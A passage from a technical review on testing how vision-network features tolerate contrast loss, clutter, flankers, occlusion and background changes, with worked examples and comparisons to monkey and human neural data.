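Neurons in the visual system face the same problem, and neuroscientists often describe their solution as divisive normalization. Each unit's drive is divided by the pooled drive of its neighbours:

$$R_i=\frac{d_i}{s+\sum_j w_j d_j},$$

where the weights $w_j$ determine how much each neighbour counts and $s$ is a constant. Suppose that $s=1$ and that a unit's own drive and the pooled drive are both 10 at full contrast. The response is 10/11, or 0.91. At half contrast it is 5/6, or 0.83, and at 10% contrast it is 1/2. The unit keeps 92% of its response at half contrast and 55% at a tenth. Its contrast-response curve climbs steeply and then flattens out. The constant $s$ sets the contrast at which the flattening begins.

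The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) treats batch normalization as another kind of divisive normalization. The two have a similar form, but when batch normalization uses stored statistics, its divisor no longer changes with the image, so it can't compensate for a change in contrast. In divisive normalization, the same mechanism that protects a feature against fading can make it more sensitive to clutter. For example, a bicycle beside a dog adds to the pooled activity in the divisor and lowers the response to the dog.

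Tests of divisive normalization in artificial networks have mostly involved segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (2022) adds the operation to U-Net, a common segmentation network, and finds that the modified network's advantage over the ordinary U-Net grows as street scenes get foggier. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) varies brightness and contrast separately and reports larger gains at low levels of both. An advantage that grows as contrast falls is good evidence that the division itself is responsible, since a generally better network would be ahead by a similar amount at every contrast level.

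Another approach puts a fixed model of early vision in front of an ordinary network. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, simulate two kinds of retinal cell, midget and parasol cells. For both, the front end measures each pixel relative to the local average brightness, then applies filters that compare a small centre with its surroundings. For parasol cells, it also divides by the local contrast. The simulated parasol cells' contrast-response curves rose more steeply and levelled off more than those of the simulated midget cells, as they do in the living retina.

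They trained networks with this front end, with an older one that imitates the primary visual cortex (V1) using striped filters, and with both in sequence. They tested the networks on small photographs with 75 kinds of degradation, and lower contrast is only one of the changes. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with the ordinary network, so a gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 30% to 33%.

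| Front end | ResNet-18, degraded images | VGG-16, degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | +10.3% | +2.8% |
| Retina only | +12.7% | +13.7% |
| Retina and V1 | +18.1% | +20.7% |

On clean images, the retina front end reduced the networks' accuracy by 0.7% to 4% in relative terms. The improvement covered every category of degradation, including noise and blur, so it can't all come from handling contrast. Piper and colleagues didn't test the parts of the front end separately, and the filters may have contributed more than the division did. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) places a filter modelled on connections between the retina's light-sensitive cells in front of several networks, but the improvement it reports is in adversarial robustness.

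### Contrast tests on recent models

The low-contrast results so far for trained classifiers all come from networks of the 2010s. Cai and colleagues tested 45 more recent encoders, networks that turn a picture into activations for other systems to use. These included several sizes of DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and OpenCLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. They showed each encoder a faint striped patch and a uniform grey field and measured the angle between the two lists of activations. An angle of zero means that the encoder's output does not distinguish the patch from plain grey.

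No encoder matched human sensitivity to faint patterns. The encoders tended to be less sensitive at low contrast, and some gave an angle of zero for most patterns near the limit of human vision. OpenCLIP responded very irregularly as the stripes became finer. Agreement was better for clearly visible patterns. People judge coarse and fine stripes of the same physical contrast to be about equally strong, and DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly did the equivalent, except for the coarsest stripes. Both also came close to people in how much harder a patch is to detect on top of another strong pattern. Dividing responses by a pool of responses would also produce this effect. Agreement with people wasn't related to an encoder's size or its performance on tasks such as recognition, so a tester can't assume that a stronger model has more contrast-tolerant features.

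The angle covers all of an encoder's features at once. It also ignores the overall length of the activations, so it doesn't change if every response shrinks by the same proportion. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) measures single features in recent vision transformers, including neurons and SAE features, but only at maximum contrast. It uses striped patches at 36 orientations, with five stripe widths and four placements of the stripes. The selective features typically responded to orientations up to 15° to 40° on either side of the preferred one.

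Repeating those 720 images at six contrast levels would take 4,320 images, which any of these models could process quickly, and would give a contrast-response curve for every feature. It would also help distinguish the mechanisms discussed above. If thresholds dominate, each feature's range of orientations should narrow as the stripes fade, just as the dog, fox and cat responses of 7, 5 and 2 became 2, 1 and 0. If normalization dominates, the range should stay about the same until the position codes take over.

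## Testing features under clutter

A clutter test adds things to a picture without changing the target object's pixels, and measures how the feature's response changes. Three kinds of clutter need separate tests because they disturb features at different points in the network. A flanker close to the target, such as a bicycle beside a dog, falls within the same filter windows in the first layers, so the edges of the two objects mix there. Several whole objects spread over the frame may never share an early window, but the network combines their responses later, when it pools over positions. A natural background interferes at both stages, because it touches the dog on every side and fills the rest of the frame. It may also contain things the feature relies on, such as a lawn around the dog.

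### Controls for a flanker test

Testing each combination of target and flanker requires four pictures: the empty background, the target alone, the flanker alone, and the two together. The clutter tolerance index defined earlier uses the last three. The empty background is used to measure any response to the background itself. Both single-object responses include this background response, so adding them counts it twice.

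The target has to keep its position and size throughout, because moving or shrinking the dog to make room for the bicycle can lower the response before any clutter is added. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, measured both effects in the late layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. As pictures of a shoe, a car and other objects moved across a grey background, many units' responses rose to a single peak and then fell, and most units preferred objects near the centre. In AlexNet, the largest object size that still gave half the peak response was most often only about twice the smallest, although for a few units it was more than 20 times the smallest.

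The effect of spacing depends on the unit's receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network, a flanker outside the receptive field can't change the response, so placing flankers there will make any unit look perfectly tolerant of clutter. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, avoided this problem in VGG-16 by keeping only units whose responses varied from object to object at every location in the test, which excluded all units before the tenth of the 13 convolutional layers. In a vision transformer, a flanker at any distance can affect the response because attention spans the whole image.

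When the clutter consists of several whole objects, the tester keeps the target fixed and varies the number of other objects. Adding them one at a time in different orders helps because a drop in the feature's response after the fourth object may be due to that particular object rather than the number of objects.

### What a feature can do with two objects

Suppose a feature responds with 10 to the target alone and 2 to the flanker alone. The table shows three simple rules for its response to the pair. The last column divides that response by 12, the sum of the two single responses. Most of the studies below report this ratio, or the slope of a line fitted to many such pairs.

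| Rule | Response to the pair | Clutter tolerance | Ratio to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the larger | 10 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Average | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add | 12 | 1.25 | 1 |

The rules are easy to tell apart here because the flanker is much weaker than the target. If the flanker alone also gave 10, keeping the larger response and averaging would both give 10 and a ratio of 0.5. Testing with pairs of equally effective objects therefore can't show whether a feature ignores clutter or averages the responses.

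Pooling can produce two of these rules. For example, a channel with four positions might have the map 40, 0, 0, 0 for the dog and 0, 0, 0, 8 for the bicycle. If the objects are far enough apart that neither changes the response at the other's position, the map for the pair is 40, 0, 0, 8. Max-pooling over the whole map gives 40 with or without the bicycle, so it keeps the larger response. Average pooling gives 10 for the dog, 2 for the bicycle and 12 for both, so it adds the two responses rather than averaging them.

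When two objects appear together, their weighted inputs to a unit add, but the threshold is subtracted only once, so the response to the pair can exceed the sum of the responses to each object alone. If a dog gives the unit an input of 13, a bicycle gives 5 and the threshold is 3, the unit responds with 10 to the dog, 2 to the bicycle and 15 to both.

Clutter can also lower a unit's response through negative (suppressive) weights. Suppose the dog contributes 10 to a unit's total and the bicycle contributes −4. The bicycle alone gives a response of 0 because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, but adding it to the dog lowers the response from 10 to 6. A flanker that produces no response by itself can therefore still reduce the response to another object.

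Suppression can also look like averaging. A unit might respond with 6 to an empty picture, with a dog adding 4 and a bicycle subtracting 4. Its response is then 10 to the dog alone, 2 to the bicycle alone and 6 to both, the same as an averaging unit's. Adding a second bicycle distinguishes the two, because suppression lowers the response to 2, whereas averaging 10, 2 and 2 gives about 4.7.

Genuine averaging can come from divisive normalization. Let the target and flanker produce drives $d_T$ and $d_F$ in the unit and pooled activities $p_T$ and $p_F$ in its neighbours. If the constant in the divisor is small enough to ignore, the single responses are $R_T=d_T/p_T$ and $R_F=d_F/p_F$, and the pair gives

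$$R_{\text{pair}}=\frac{d_T+d_F}{p_T+p_F}=w\,R_T+(1-w)\,R_F,\qquad w=\frac{p_T}{p_T+p_F}.$$

Suppose the target's drive is 100, the flanker's is 20, and each object produces a pooled activity of 10. The unit's response is then 10 to the target alone, 2 to the flanker alone and 120/20, or 6, to the pair. If the neighbouring units share the unit's preference for the target, the flanker barely activates them. With a flanker drive of 2 and a pooled activity of 1, the response to the flanker alone is still 2, but the response to the pair rises to 102/11, or about 9.3. The same mechanism can therefore produce the average of the two responses or something close to the larger one, depending on what the neighbouring units prefer.

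*Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* applies this explanation to neurons in a region of monkey cortex where nearly all cells prefer faces. When a face appeared on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere, and another object appeared on the same side as that hemisphere, the median weight $w$ on the face was between 0.84 and 0.96 at every contrast tested. When the two were swapped, the median weight on the face rose from 0.21 to 0.78 as the face's contrast increased and the object's decreased. The rule is therefore not a fixed property of a cell, and researchers should likewise vary the flanker's type, side and contrast before assigning a rule to an artificial feature.

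Ordinary transformer attention also computes weighted averages, because the weights a patch applies to other patches are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a dog patch and a bicycle patch have values of 10 and 2 along some direction. If another patch weights them equally, the result is 6. If it gives the dog patch 90% of the weight, the result is 9.2. The effect of a flanker, such as the bicycle, on a feature therefore depends largely on how much attention it draws away from the target.

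Averaging halves a feature's absolute tolerance but preserves its relative tolerance. If a flanker alone evokes a response of 2, adding it changes the responses to four targets from 10, 6, 4 and 2 to 6, 4, 3 and 2. The order stays the same, but the differences are half as large. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* cites simulations showing that a population of averaging neurons can support some recognition in clutter, but significantly less than a population that keeps the larger response.

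### Object pairs in AlexNet and VGG-16

In 2005, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo reported that neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex respond to a pair of objects with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. Tripp repeated the experiment on the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, using 16 pairs made by placing one of four images above the centre of a grey picture and one of four others below it. In each of these layers, the typical response to a pair lay between the average and the sum of the single responses. The units also varied much more than the neurons did.

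Tripp concludes that the networks normalize their responses less strongly than the cortex does. The result is also compatible with units that keep the larger of the two responses, since their ratio always lies between 0.5 and 1. Tripp plotted the 100 AlexNet units with the strongest responses to pairs, which favours units that add the two responses. A random selection showed a similar pattern, but with more weak responses.

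Jacob and colleagues applied the same idea to VGG-16 with groups of two and three objects. They plotted the units' responses to each group against the sum of their responses to the individual objects and fitted a line. If units average their responses to the individual objects, the slope should be 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. In a late layer, the slopes were 0.60 and 0.42. Over the later layers, they fell almost steadily towards the values for monkey neurons.

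The same network with random weights appeared to average perfectly, with a slope of 0.5 for pairs, because its units hardly distinguished between pictures. In the layer that Jacob and colleagues checked, the activations for any two natural images had a correlation of about 0.98. If a unit's response is 3 to the dog, 3 to the bicycle and 3 to both together, the ratio of the pair response to the sum of the single responses is 3/6, whatever happens inside the network. A slope near 0.5 therefore counts as averaging only if the unit's responses to single objects differ.

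### What a layer's slope can hide

A slope for a whole layer doesn't describe its individual units. Suppose two units both respond with 10 to the dog and 2 to the bicycle, but one responds with 3 to the pair and the other with 9. Dividing each unit's response to the pair by the sum of its responses to the two objects alone gives ratios of 0.25 and 0.75. These average to 0.5, and the units' total response of 12 to the pair is what averaging predicts. Yet adding the bicycle to the dog lowers the first unit's response by 70% and the second's by only 10%.

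Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, looked for this kind of variation. Ten people in a brain scanner viewed bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, singly and in pairs with one object above the other. The researchers measured activity in the lateral occipital cortex, the human counterpart of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. They then showed the same kinds of pictures to AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, and analysed three high layers of each. (The preprint by Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), *Representing Multiple Visual Objects in the Human Brain and Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.)

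The overall slopes of 8 of the 15 network layers did not differ significantly from the human slope of 0.57. But when the researchers calculated a slope for each unit, only 5% to 35% of the units in a layer fell between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75% of voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that the scanner measures as single points. One GoogLeNet layer had an overall slope of 0.53, closer to perfect averaging than the brain's, but its responses were not spread around the fitted line the way the brain's were.

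Mocz and colleagues also compared the pattern of activation across all units for a pair of objects with the average of the patterns for each object alone. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in every layer, but only the last ResNet-50 layer matched the brain after correction for scanner noise. Restricting the comparison to units with slopes near 0.5 improved the match in 10 of the other 14 layers, but brought only three to the brain's level. CORnet-S did no better than the other networks. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, improved some layers' slopes but not their patterns.

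The contrast between 75% and 5% to 35% probably overstates how much brains and networks differ. A voxel contains millions of neurons, and the sum of many varied neurons will tend to have a slope close to their overall average, even if few of them average individually. Single neurons are a fairer comparison for single units, and their responses did cluster around the average in the 2005 recordings, so some difference is likely to remain.

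A slope far from 0.5 also doesn't mean that a feature is fragile. In the two-unit example, the unit with a ratio of 0.75 is more tolerant. Mocz and colleagues conclude that these networks distort an object's representation when another object is present, but this conclusion is about the whole pattern. For a single feature, the tester still needs to measure clutter tolerance, preferably as a distribution over many flankers.

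### Crowding by nearby flankers

Crowding is a limitation of human vision in which people can't recognise an object because other objects are close to it, even though nothing covers it. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, tested for a similar effect in small convolutional networks. They trained the networks to recognise even-numbered handwritten digits in isolation, then placed one or two other characters beside the digits. They measured the networks' accuracy rather than the responses of features.

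Accuracy fell as the researchers added flankers or moved them closer to the target. Volokitin and colleagues attribute the effect of distance mainly to pooling, which merges responses from neighbouring positions. Similarity may also matter. Odd digits lowered accuracy slightly more than handwritten characters from other alphabets did, and the researchers think this is because odd digits look more like the even targets.

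Printed letters in decorative fonts broke this pattern. They look less like handwritten digits than the other flankers do, but they impaired recognition more than odd digits did. About 40% of the pixels in these letter images were white, compared with about 20% for odd digits and foreign characters, and the letters had more edges to activate the filters. A test of whether a fox disrupts a dog feature more than a bicycle does should therefore match the two flankers for size, contrast and amount of edge. Otherwise, it may measure the effects of those differences instead of the effect of similarity.

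The digits were so small that this is an extreme test for an ordinary network. Each digit was 120 pixels wide in a picture of 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which the researchers reduced to 60 by 60, so it was less than four pixels wide when it reached the network. A single first-layer filter was five pixels wide and could cover parts of both the digit and its neighbour. The results show that crowding can happen, but not how severe it is for larger objects, such as a dog that fills a third of a photograph.

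Training with flankers helped only with the arrangement used in training. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on digits with the same odd digit 120 pixels away on either side. The networks recognised digits in this arrangement better than isolated ones. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits, although the wider spacing should have made the task easier. The researchers conclude that robustness to all clutter would require training on every arrangement, which isn't feasible. But their experiment used a single training arrangement, so it doesn't show whether training on a wide variety of arrangements would improve recognition in new ones. Tests should include spacings that are unlikely to have occurred in training.

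A second type of network processes the picture at several scales. Crowding was worse when this network merged all the scales after the first layer than when it merged them at the end. The paper's abstract has a broader claim, that pooling in early layers leads to more crowding, but this result concerns only pooling across scales. In the ordinary networks, pooling over positions improved the recognition of isolated digits.

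The multi-scale network imitates the way the eye sees finer detail at the centre of its gaze than at the edges. It takes 11 square crops around the centre of the picture, from 60 to 1,920 pixels wide, shrinks the larger ones to 60 by 60 pixels, applies the same filters to all of them and keeps the largest response across scales. When a digit is in the centre, the 120-pixel crop contains all of it and none of a flanker 120 pixels away, which probably explains much of the network's success with central targets.

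The advantage disappeared for targets away from the centre, where the small crops miss the digit and may contain a flanker instead. It also depended on the small crops, which contain proportionally more of the digit, dominating the maximum. When the researchers rescaled the crops to contribute equally, accuracy became the same at every position and the extra robustness at the centre disappeared. The network therefore needs a way to select where to centre the crops, and in a photograph with several objects that may be as hard as recognising them.

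### When clutter covers the target

To test occlusion, Tripp drew black outlines of simple shapes on a noisy background and replaced blocks of pixels with black squares. Like monkey neurons, units in AlexNet and VGG-16 tended to keep their order of preference among the shapes while their responses weakened. But the units lost more of their response than the neurons did. When half of the picture was covered, VGG-16's second-last layer responded weakly and almost equally to every shape, so relative tolerance was lost too.

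Some of the loss came from the squares themselves rather than from the missing parts of the shape. Drawing the shapes in red to distinguish them from the black squares reduced this loss, as did blurring the squares to imitate the moving occluders in one version of the monkey experiment. With blurred squares, AlexNet's responses were similar to the neurons'. To separate the two effects, a tester can hide the same part of the dog once with a sharp-edged object and once by fading it smoothly into the background. Any extra loss with the sharp-edged object is due to interference from that object.

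### Swapping the background

Moving the dog from a lawn to a street removes the lawn from the image and adds the street. A drop in the feature's response doesn't by itself show which change mattered. In the table's invented example, the responses of two features both fall from 10 to 7.

| Picture | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on lawn | 10 | 10 |
| Lawn alone | 3 | 0 |
| Street alone | 0 | 0 |
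| Dog on street | 7 | 7 |

The first feature responds to lawns as well as dogs, and its loss of 3 equals the lawn's contribution, so its response to the dog may not have changed. The second feature does not respond to either background when it is empty, so the most likely explanation is that the street suppresses its response to the dog. Alternatively, the lawn could boost the response only when a dog is present. Showing the dog on plain grey would help distinguish these explanations, since the response should return to 10 if the street was suppressing it.

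The seam around a pasted dog could lower the feature's response on any new background. Pasting the same dog onto both a street and a different lawn controls for this. Both pictures have a seam and an unfamiliar background, so the difference in the feature's response reflects what the background shows. The comparison needs many backgrounds because a single street may contain something that strongly affects the feature. The best-known study of backgrounds in object recognition is *Noise or Signal*, by Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry (2020), which later work cites as evidence that networks are more sensitive to context than people are.

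Jacob and colleagues compared objects in expected and unexpected scenes, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. Across 40 pairs of scenes, the accuracy of VGG-16's first guess fell by 27% in the unexpected scenes, and its accuracy fell by 20% when any of its top five guesses could count. In two earlier studies with the same scenes, people's accuracy fell by 14% and 13%. The researchers also measured how far each scene's activations were from the average activations for its object. This distance was greater for unexpected scenes, but only in the later layers of the networks.

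This suggests that features in early layers respond to the object and its surroundings, but not to whether the two belong together. The measurement covers whole layers, though, so it can't show whether a hatchet feature weakened or supermarket features became active alongside it. Testing an unfitting background is also different from testing a cluttered one. A hatchet fits in a cluttered workshop, where similar edges surround it, and is out of place on an empty beach, which adds almost nothing to the image.

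Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on isolated handwritten digits, then tested them on digits placed against busy backgrounds, using photographs of places. Only the multi-scale network whose small crops dominated could recognise the digits, and only when they were near the centre. The surroundings had little effect on this network when one of its crops excluded most of them.

### Transformers and vision-language models

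Vision transformers, like older convolutional networks, respond to several objects with less than the sum of their responses to each object alone. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, ran the tests from the 2021 study on 32 networks, including several vision transformers. They found this effect, called multiple-object normalization, in every architecture, whether the networks were trained on objects, scenes or faces, and with or without labels. Both convolutional networks and transformers also recognized objects better in fitting scenes.

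The scores ran from −1 to 1, and Rajesh and colleagues took any positive score to mean the property was present. A transformer could therefore pass even if its units combined objects in very different ways, as the units Mocz and colleagues studied did. A distribution of slopes over single units or SAE features would show whether this was the case.

Research on newer models has mostly measured whole-image embeddings or the models' answers. CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions, turns each picture or caption into one vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more labelled objects an everyday photograph contains, the less its vector resembles that of any one object's label. Photographs with more than six to eight objects matched the labels only about as well as images of random noise did.

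Some of this decline follows from geometry. If a picture's vector were an equal blend of $k$ perpendicular object vectors of length 1, its cosine similarity to each of them would be $1/\sqrt{k}$. The similarity would be 0.5 for four objects and 0.35 for eight, even though the blend still contains every object. CLIP's vectors are not perpendicular, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A low similarity to "dog" in a crowded photograph therefore doesn't prove that the vector has lost the information about the dog.

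Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's image vector records which colour belongs to which object. They trained simple linear classifiers to read an object's colour from the vector, using computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. For scenes with two objects, the classifiers were right 96% of the time on new combinations, compared with 12% for guessing. The classifiers reached only 66% on a version of CLIP trained to register colours without linking them to objects. But the original CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, barely above chance.

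So in scenes with two objects, the image vector held the information, but the comparison with the caption did not use it. A linear adjustment to the caption vectors improved the matching without retraining CLIP. As the researchers added more objects, the colour classifiers' accuracy fell to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for captions. Koishigarina and colleagues describe the information as robust to more objects, especially in text. For images, 60% is still far above chance, but the drop is considerable, and adjusting the captions cannot reverse it.

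Large objects may also crowd out small ones. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps which parts of a picture support a given label in CLIP. In photographs dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, the map for "person" highlighted seemingly random places outside the large object, often barely overlapping the person. The evidence is only a few illustrative photographs, but it is a reason to test a feature on a small target beside a large object as well as on two objects of equal size.

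Models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about a picture are still vulnerable to clutter. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), each added visual distractor lowered accuracy but hardly changed the length of the reasoning, whereas irrelevant text in the question made the reasoning longer. Visual distractors did the most harm when their meaning conflicted with the target, and little or none when it agreed.

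This can be reconciled with the idea that flankers do more harm when they look more like the target. An odd digit is always a different digit from an even target, while an object that agrees in meaning with the target may support the same answer. To separate the effects of appearance and meaning, a tester can use flankers that look like the target but belong to another class, and flankers from the same class that look different. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a suitable format borrowed from psychology, in which the model has to identify an arrow or emoji surrounded by distracting icons.

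To test a single feature in a transformer, it helps to record its response at the target's own patches, its pooled response and the model's answer. If the response at the dog's patches falls when the bicycle appears, attention has carried the bicycle's influence into those patches. For an SAE that keeps only its $k$ largest entries, the tester should first check the feature's value before that selection, since the bicycle's entries may have displaced it. If the response at the dog's patches holds but the pooled response falls, the change happened in the pooling. If both hold and the model still answers "bicycle", the dog feature was robust to the clutter and the error arose in the readout.

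## Whether more specific features are more fragile

Two simple arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether a feature's specificity predicts its tolerance of shifts, fading and flankers.

One argument is that a feature is guaranteed to be tolerant if it responds only to a distinctive enough combination of parts. If only dogs have that combination, for example, a bicycle or a street should not be able to imitate it. Zoccolan and colleagues trace the idea to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one person or thing in any view. They also mention recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, where some neurons respond only to particular objects regardless of size, pose and clutter.

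The opposing argument is that more specific features are more fragile because they depend on more conditions. A feature that needs a snout, an ear and fur fails if any of them is missing, so a shift or a flanker can disrupt it in more ways than it can disrupt a feature that needs only fur.

Comparing early layers with late ones can't show whether more specific features are more fragile, because specificity and tolerance both tend to increase with depth. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that median sparseness in AlexNet is 0.90 in the first two layers after the convolutions and much lower in the first four convolutional layers. Pospisil and colleagues found that position tolerance in the same network also increases with depth. Pooling units from every layer may therefore make more specific units look more tolerant, even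 if they are less tolerant within each layer.

### The trade-off in monkey neurons

Zoccolan and colleagues compared neurons within a single stage, the front part of the inferotemporal cortex. They recorded 94 neurons in two monkeys while greyscale pictures appeared at a rate of five per second and the monkeys watched for a red triangle. They measured sparseness using 213 pictures, most of which showed ordinary objects, two from each of 94 categories. The rest included blended shapes, textures and a blank frame.

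They then changed each neuron's reference object in four ways. They showed it at nine heights in the visual field, at four sizes from 1° to 6° of visual angle, beside each of six flankers, and at contrasts of 1.5%, 2% and 3%, far below its usual contrast of about 33%. They tested the effect of size on only 52 of the neurons.

Sparseness ranged from 0.05 to 0.94 and correlated negatively with every measure of tolerance. The correlations were between −0.3 and −0.46, and all were statistically significant. The less selective neurons (sparseness of at most 0.35) responded over an area more than twice as wide as the more selective ones (at least 0.64). Flankers hardly affected the less selective group, whose clutter tolerance was about 1, but they lowered the clutter tolerance of the more selective group to about 0.5, the value that averaging produces.

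Sparseness accounts for only roughly 9% to 21% of the variation in tolerance (the squares of these correlations), so it is a poor guide to how tolerant any single neuron will be. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement noise, since the researchers could show only a few versions of each reference object. The four kinds of tolerance were also only weakly related, so a neuron that withstands a flanker may not withstand fading.

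The clutter result helps to explain the averaging that Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo reported in 2005. They had chosen about half of their neurons for being very selective, and the mean clutter tolerance in that study was 0.57. The 2007 study accepted almost any responsive neuron, and its mean was 0.74. The average clutter tolerance a study finds therefore depends on how specific its chosen neurons are, and the same could be true of units in a network.

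### Checks for a spurious correlation

Zoccolan and colleagues ruled out shared measurement noise as the cause of the correlation by splitting the presentations of the reference object, but other explanations remained.

The trade-off does not seem to come from differences in the pictures' size and contrast. A neuron that responded weakly to faint pictures would respond to fewer of the 213 and do badly on the contrast test. But the selective neurons' responses depended less on area and contrast than the unselective neurons' did, which would weaken the trade-off. The researchers also measured how selective 49 neurons were among blends of two similar shapes, which differ little in size and contrast. This selectivity correlated negatively with all four kinds of tolerance too.

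For clutter, the main concern was that the flankers drove the unselective neurons more strongly. When Zoccolan and colleagues restricted the analysis to flankers that evoked almost no response in either group, the difference in clutter tolerance remained. In 16 cases, several neurons of differing selectivity happened to share a flanker. Within these sets, clutter tolerance fell as sparseness increased, with an average slope of −0.52, close to the −0.54 for strongly responding neurons in the whole sample.

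The trade-off was also present among the excitatory neurons alone, so a mixture of cell types does not fully explain the correlation. A mixture could have created a correlation because the neurons that appeared to be inhibitory were both less selective and more tolerant than the rest.

The contrast result seems the least secure of the four. The researchers lowered the contrast of an object shown 2.5° above each neuron's preferred position. Selective neurons respond over a smaller area, so the object would more often have been near the edge of that area, where the response is already weak and a smaller drop would end it. The researchers excluded neurons whose response there was below 25% of the response at the preferred position, but some of the sensitivity to position could still have shown up as sensitivity to contrast.

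### How often preferences reversed

All these results concern absolute tolerance. As a rough check on relative tolerance, Zoccolan and colleagues also moved, resized and lowered the contrast of an object that the neuron hardly responded to, and counted how often it produced a stronger response than the reference object.

| Change | Reversals, highly selective neurons | Reversals, weakly selective neurons |
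|---|---|---|
| Position | 15% | 7% |
| Size | 0% | 4% |
| Contrast | 23% | 14% |

The reversals were small. At the reference position, the difference between the neuron's responses to the two objects averaged 3.97 standard deviations of the response. In the reversed cases, it averaged between −0.24 and −0.64. Zoccolan and colleagues conclude that most reversals happened when the neuron had nearly stopped responding to either object and noise determined which response was larger.

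That is plausible, because noise alone would reverse the preference about half of the time in a neuron that no longer responded. The preference could therefore have disappeared in more than the 23% of cases where it reversed under contrast changes. The test was also easy, since it compared one of each neuron's best objects with one of its worst. Testing whether a neuron keeps preferring one object to a similar one, such as a dog to a fox, would be harder.

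### A feature as a soft AND

To explain the trade-off, Zoccolan and colleagues model a neuron as a soft version of the logical operation AND. The neuron has $k$ inputs, and it responds fully only if every input $x_i$ is at its preferred value $c_i$:

$$R=\prod_{i=1}^{k} e^{-(x_i-c_i)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Each factor is a bell curve that equals 1 at the preferred value and falls as the input moves away from it. The tuning width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Because the factors multiply, a single badly mismatched input suppresses the whole response.

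Suppose that a change to the image displaces each input by one tuning width with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A displaced input contributes a factor of $e^{-1/2}\approx 0.607$, and an undisturbed one contributes 1. The average factor is

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.607\approx 0.882,$$

so the expected response is $0.882^k$. To see how specificity changes, suppose also that a random picture brings any one input close enough to its preferred value 40% of the time. All $k$ inputs then match at once in a share $0.4^k$ of pictures.

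| Inputs | Expected response after the change | Share of random pictures that match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.01% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction is general. Adding inputs makes the feature more specific and less tolerant at the same time.

Narrower tuning also lowers the expected response when the number of inputs is fixed. If $\sigma$ is halved, the same displacement equals two tuning widths and contributes a factor of $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$. The expected response of the two-input feature then drops from 0.78 to 0.55.

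### Pooling over alternatives

A visual system can also build in tolerance by letting any one of several detectors satisfy a condition. This is a soft OR, and the usual example is taking the maximum over several positions. Suppose each of the ten inputs is now the better match from two detectors, such as detectors for a snout in two neighbouring places. An input is then displaced only if both detectors are, which has probability $0.3^2=0.09$ if they fail independently. The average factor rises to 0.965, and the expected response rises from 0.28 to 0.70.

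The drawback of accepting alternatives is that the feature matches more pictures. Each input now matches a random picture 64% of the time instead of 40%, so all ten match in about 1% of pictures, roughly a hundred times as many as before. How much this matters depends on what the extra pictures show. If they mostly show the same snout in a slightly different place, the feature still responds to just as specific a set of objects.

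So a soft OR can weaken the trade-off for position, where the alternatives form an orderly list. For clutter, it is less obvious what the alternatives would be. Taking a maximum can even let a flanker interfere, because a strong edge from the bicycle may replace the value from the snout. In the Gaussian model, an input that is too large is as bad a match as one that is too small.

Zoccolan and colleagues tested the combination in a hierarchical model of the visual pathway, which alternates layers of soft ANDs with layers that take maxima over positions and sizes. They showed the model the same pictures the monkeys had seen and set each top-level unit to prefer one of the objects. When they varied the number of inputs to these units, specificity and tolerance traded off much as they did in the recordings. The trade-off appeared even for changes in position and size, which taking maxima is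 meant to make the units tolerate. Varying the tuning width instead gave a similar result.

This shows that soft ANDs are enough to produce the pattern, but not that a trained network has it, because the researchers designed the hierarchy by hand and chose which property of the top units to vary. A network trained end to end on a large collection of photographs could learn to give its most specific units the most pooling, if that reduces its errors.

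### When extra inputs don't add fragility

The calculation assumes that inputs fail independently, but often they don't. If a single event displaces all the inputs together, again with probability 0.3, the expected response is 0.81 for two inputs and 0.70 for ten, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.78 and 0.28. These averages don't show that, in the disturbed pictures, the two-input feature keeps 37% of its response while the ten-input feature keeps less than 1%. A tester should therefore look at the spread of responses as well as their mean.

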